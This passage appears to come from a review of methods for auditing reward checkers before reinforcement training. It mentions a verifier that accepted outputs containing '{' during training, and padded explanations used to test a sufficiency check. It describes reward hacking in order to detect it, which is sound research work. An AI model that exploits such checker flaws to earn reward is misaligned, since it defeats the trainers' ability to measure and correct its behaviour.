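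An audit before training can find only the behaviours that someone has thought to include. The sufficiency check did badly in its audit because Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted padding and written padded explanations to test for it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier seemed better when tested on ordinary answers, and its vulnerability to "{" appeared only in training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes generating many test outputs automatically and looking for those that a checker accepts and a stricter one rejects. This tests a wider range of outputs than a handful of templates, but it requires a stricter checker, and the error rates apply only to the generated outputs.
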